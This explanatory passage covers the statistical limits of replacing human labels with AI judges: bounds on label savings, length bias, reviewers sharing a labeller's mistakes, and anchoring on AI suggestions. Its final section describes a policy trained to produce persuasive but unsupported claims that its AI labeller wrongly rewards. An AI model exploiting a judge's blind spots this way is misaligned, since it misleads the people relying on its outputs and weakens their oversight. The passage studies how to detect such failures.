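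### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Even the best of these corrections saves a limited number of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no ratings and random sampling, an unbiased method can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, ρ² is 0.375 when half the responses are good, so 200 human labels are worth 320. Having the AI judge millions more responses doesn't raise this limit.

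They then consider a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates, meaning that it agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Intuitively, such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, and measuring how these mistakes affect the total takes nearly as much human work as counting the model's failures. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels to a quarter at best.

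High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that fewer human checks are needed. Suppose 90 percent of responses are good and a judge accepts a random 90 percent of all responses. Its acceptance rate is correct and it agrees with people 82 percent of the time, but its ratings contain no information about which responses are good, so people have to check just as many. A judge can also be biased despite high agreement. With 85 percent agreement, it could overestimate or underestimate the share of good responses by up to 15 points.

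Dorner and colleagues found that using an AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half only when a strong judge evaluated much weaker models. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the savings were always below half. Choi and colleagues tested newer models, comparing Rogan–Gladen estimates with direct human checks. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

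Because of these limits on measuring a rate, a developer can't replace most of the human checks by having another AI check the labels, unless the second AI is much better than the first. AI labels can still be useful for training, where a developer needs a label for every pair and can tolerate some random errors.

Collecting more AI comparisons can't separate a preference for good responses from a preference for long ones. If an AI labeller scores a long response one point above a short one, the long response may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the labeller may be adding a point for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that both explanations fit comparisons among a fixed set of responses equally well. In real data from AI judges, using 26 times as many comparisons added no information to distinguish them.

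A statistical correction for length assumes that quality and length are unrelated. It helps when this is roughly true, but removes real quality differences from the scores when longer answers are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using ten or more trusted labels to test whether a correction improves agreement, or having the judge compare short and long versions of the same content. In their tests, correction helped several cheap judges but made no difference for the most capable ones.

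### What a larger sample does not fix

All these calculations treat the human answer as correct. If reviewers make the same mistake as the labeller, more checks only make the wrong estimate more precise. For the labeller that always prefers made-up sources, which appear in 4 percent of pairs, a 5 percent audit of 182,831 pairs would contain about 366 errors. If reviewers recognise one in five, they will report an error rate of 0.8 percent, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, when the true rate is 4 percent.

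Agreement among reviewers wouldn't reveal this either. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared how people and language models applied categories to text. An expert who didn't know which labels were human and which were AI preferred each about equally often. For several categories, two human coders agreed well but both applied the category too narrowly, and the expert sided with the AI more often. A developer can look for shared errors by mixing in pairs with known faults and measuring the share that reviewers catch. The developer can then use this share, the reviewers' sensitivity, to correct the rate they report.

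If a principle is vague and reviewers are evenly split over what it means, a thousand checks will measure the split to within about 3 percentage points but won't determine which label is right. Once someone has clarified the principle, the reviewers have to judge the affected pairs again.

Showing reviewers the AI's answer before they label can also distort the results. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others first saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. People working unaided chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent, even when they were told the suggestions came from an AI.

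Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. Those reviewers also agreed with one another more often, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of better data. The suggestions made them more confident but didn't save time.

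The effect on preference labels could be smaller, since choosing between two responses is simpler than choosing from 20 themes, but it would still be hard to notice. Suppose reviewers would agree with the AI on 75 percent of pairs if they labeled them without seeing its answer, but when shown its answer, they also accept it on half of the other pairs. Measured agreement would rise to 87.5 percent, and a larger sample would not correct this inflation.

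People can miss errors in this way even when the task has a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked emissions data that an AI had already filled in, and those who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its errors. The accuracy of the first three examples didn't affect how people handled the next seven, so showing reviewers a few obvious AI mistakes at the start may not help. Having reviewers choose before they see the AI's label avoids the problem at no extra cost per pair.

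Checks also go out of date when the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists a change in the kind of data an AI judge sees as one of the things that can distort what the policy learns. Suppose a labeller is wrong on 5 percent of ordinary pairs and on 60 percent of pairs that contain a persuasive but unsupported claim. If such claims appear in 1 percent of pairs before training, the labeller's overall error rate is about 5.6 percent. If training rewards these claims and they come to appear in 30 percent of pairs, the same labeller's error rate rises to 21.5 percent.

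To detect this, the developer has to draw new samples from the current policy's responses during training, because no number of checks on the original pairs would reveal it. About 290 checks each time would be enough to notice a rise from 5.6 to 21.5 percent, but not to find a new failure that affects one pair in 200.
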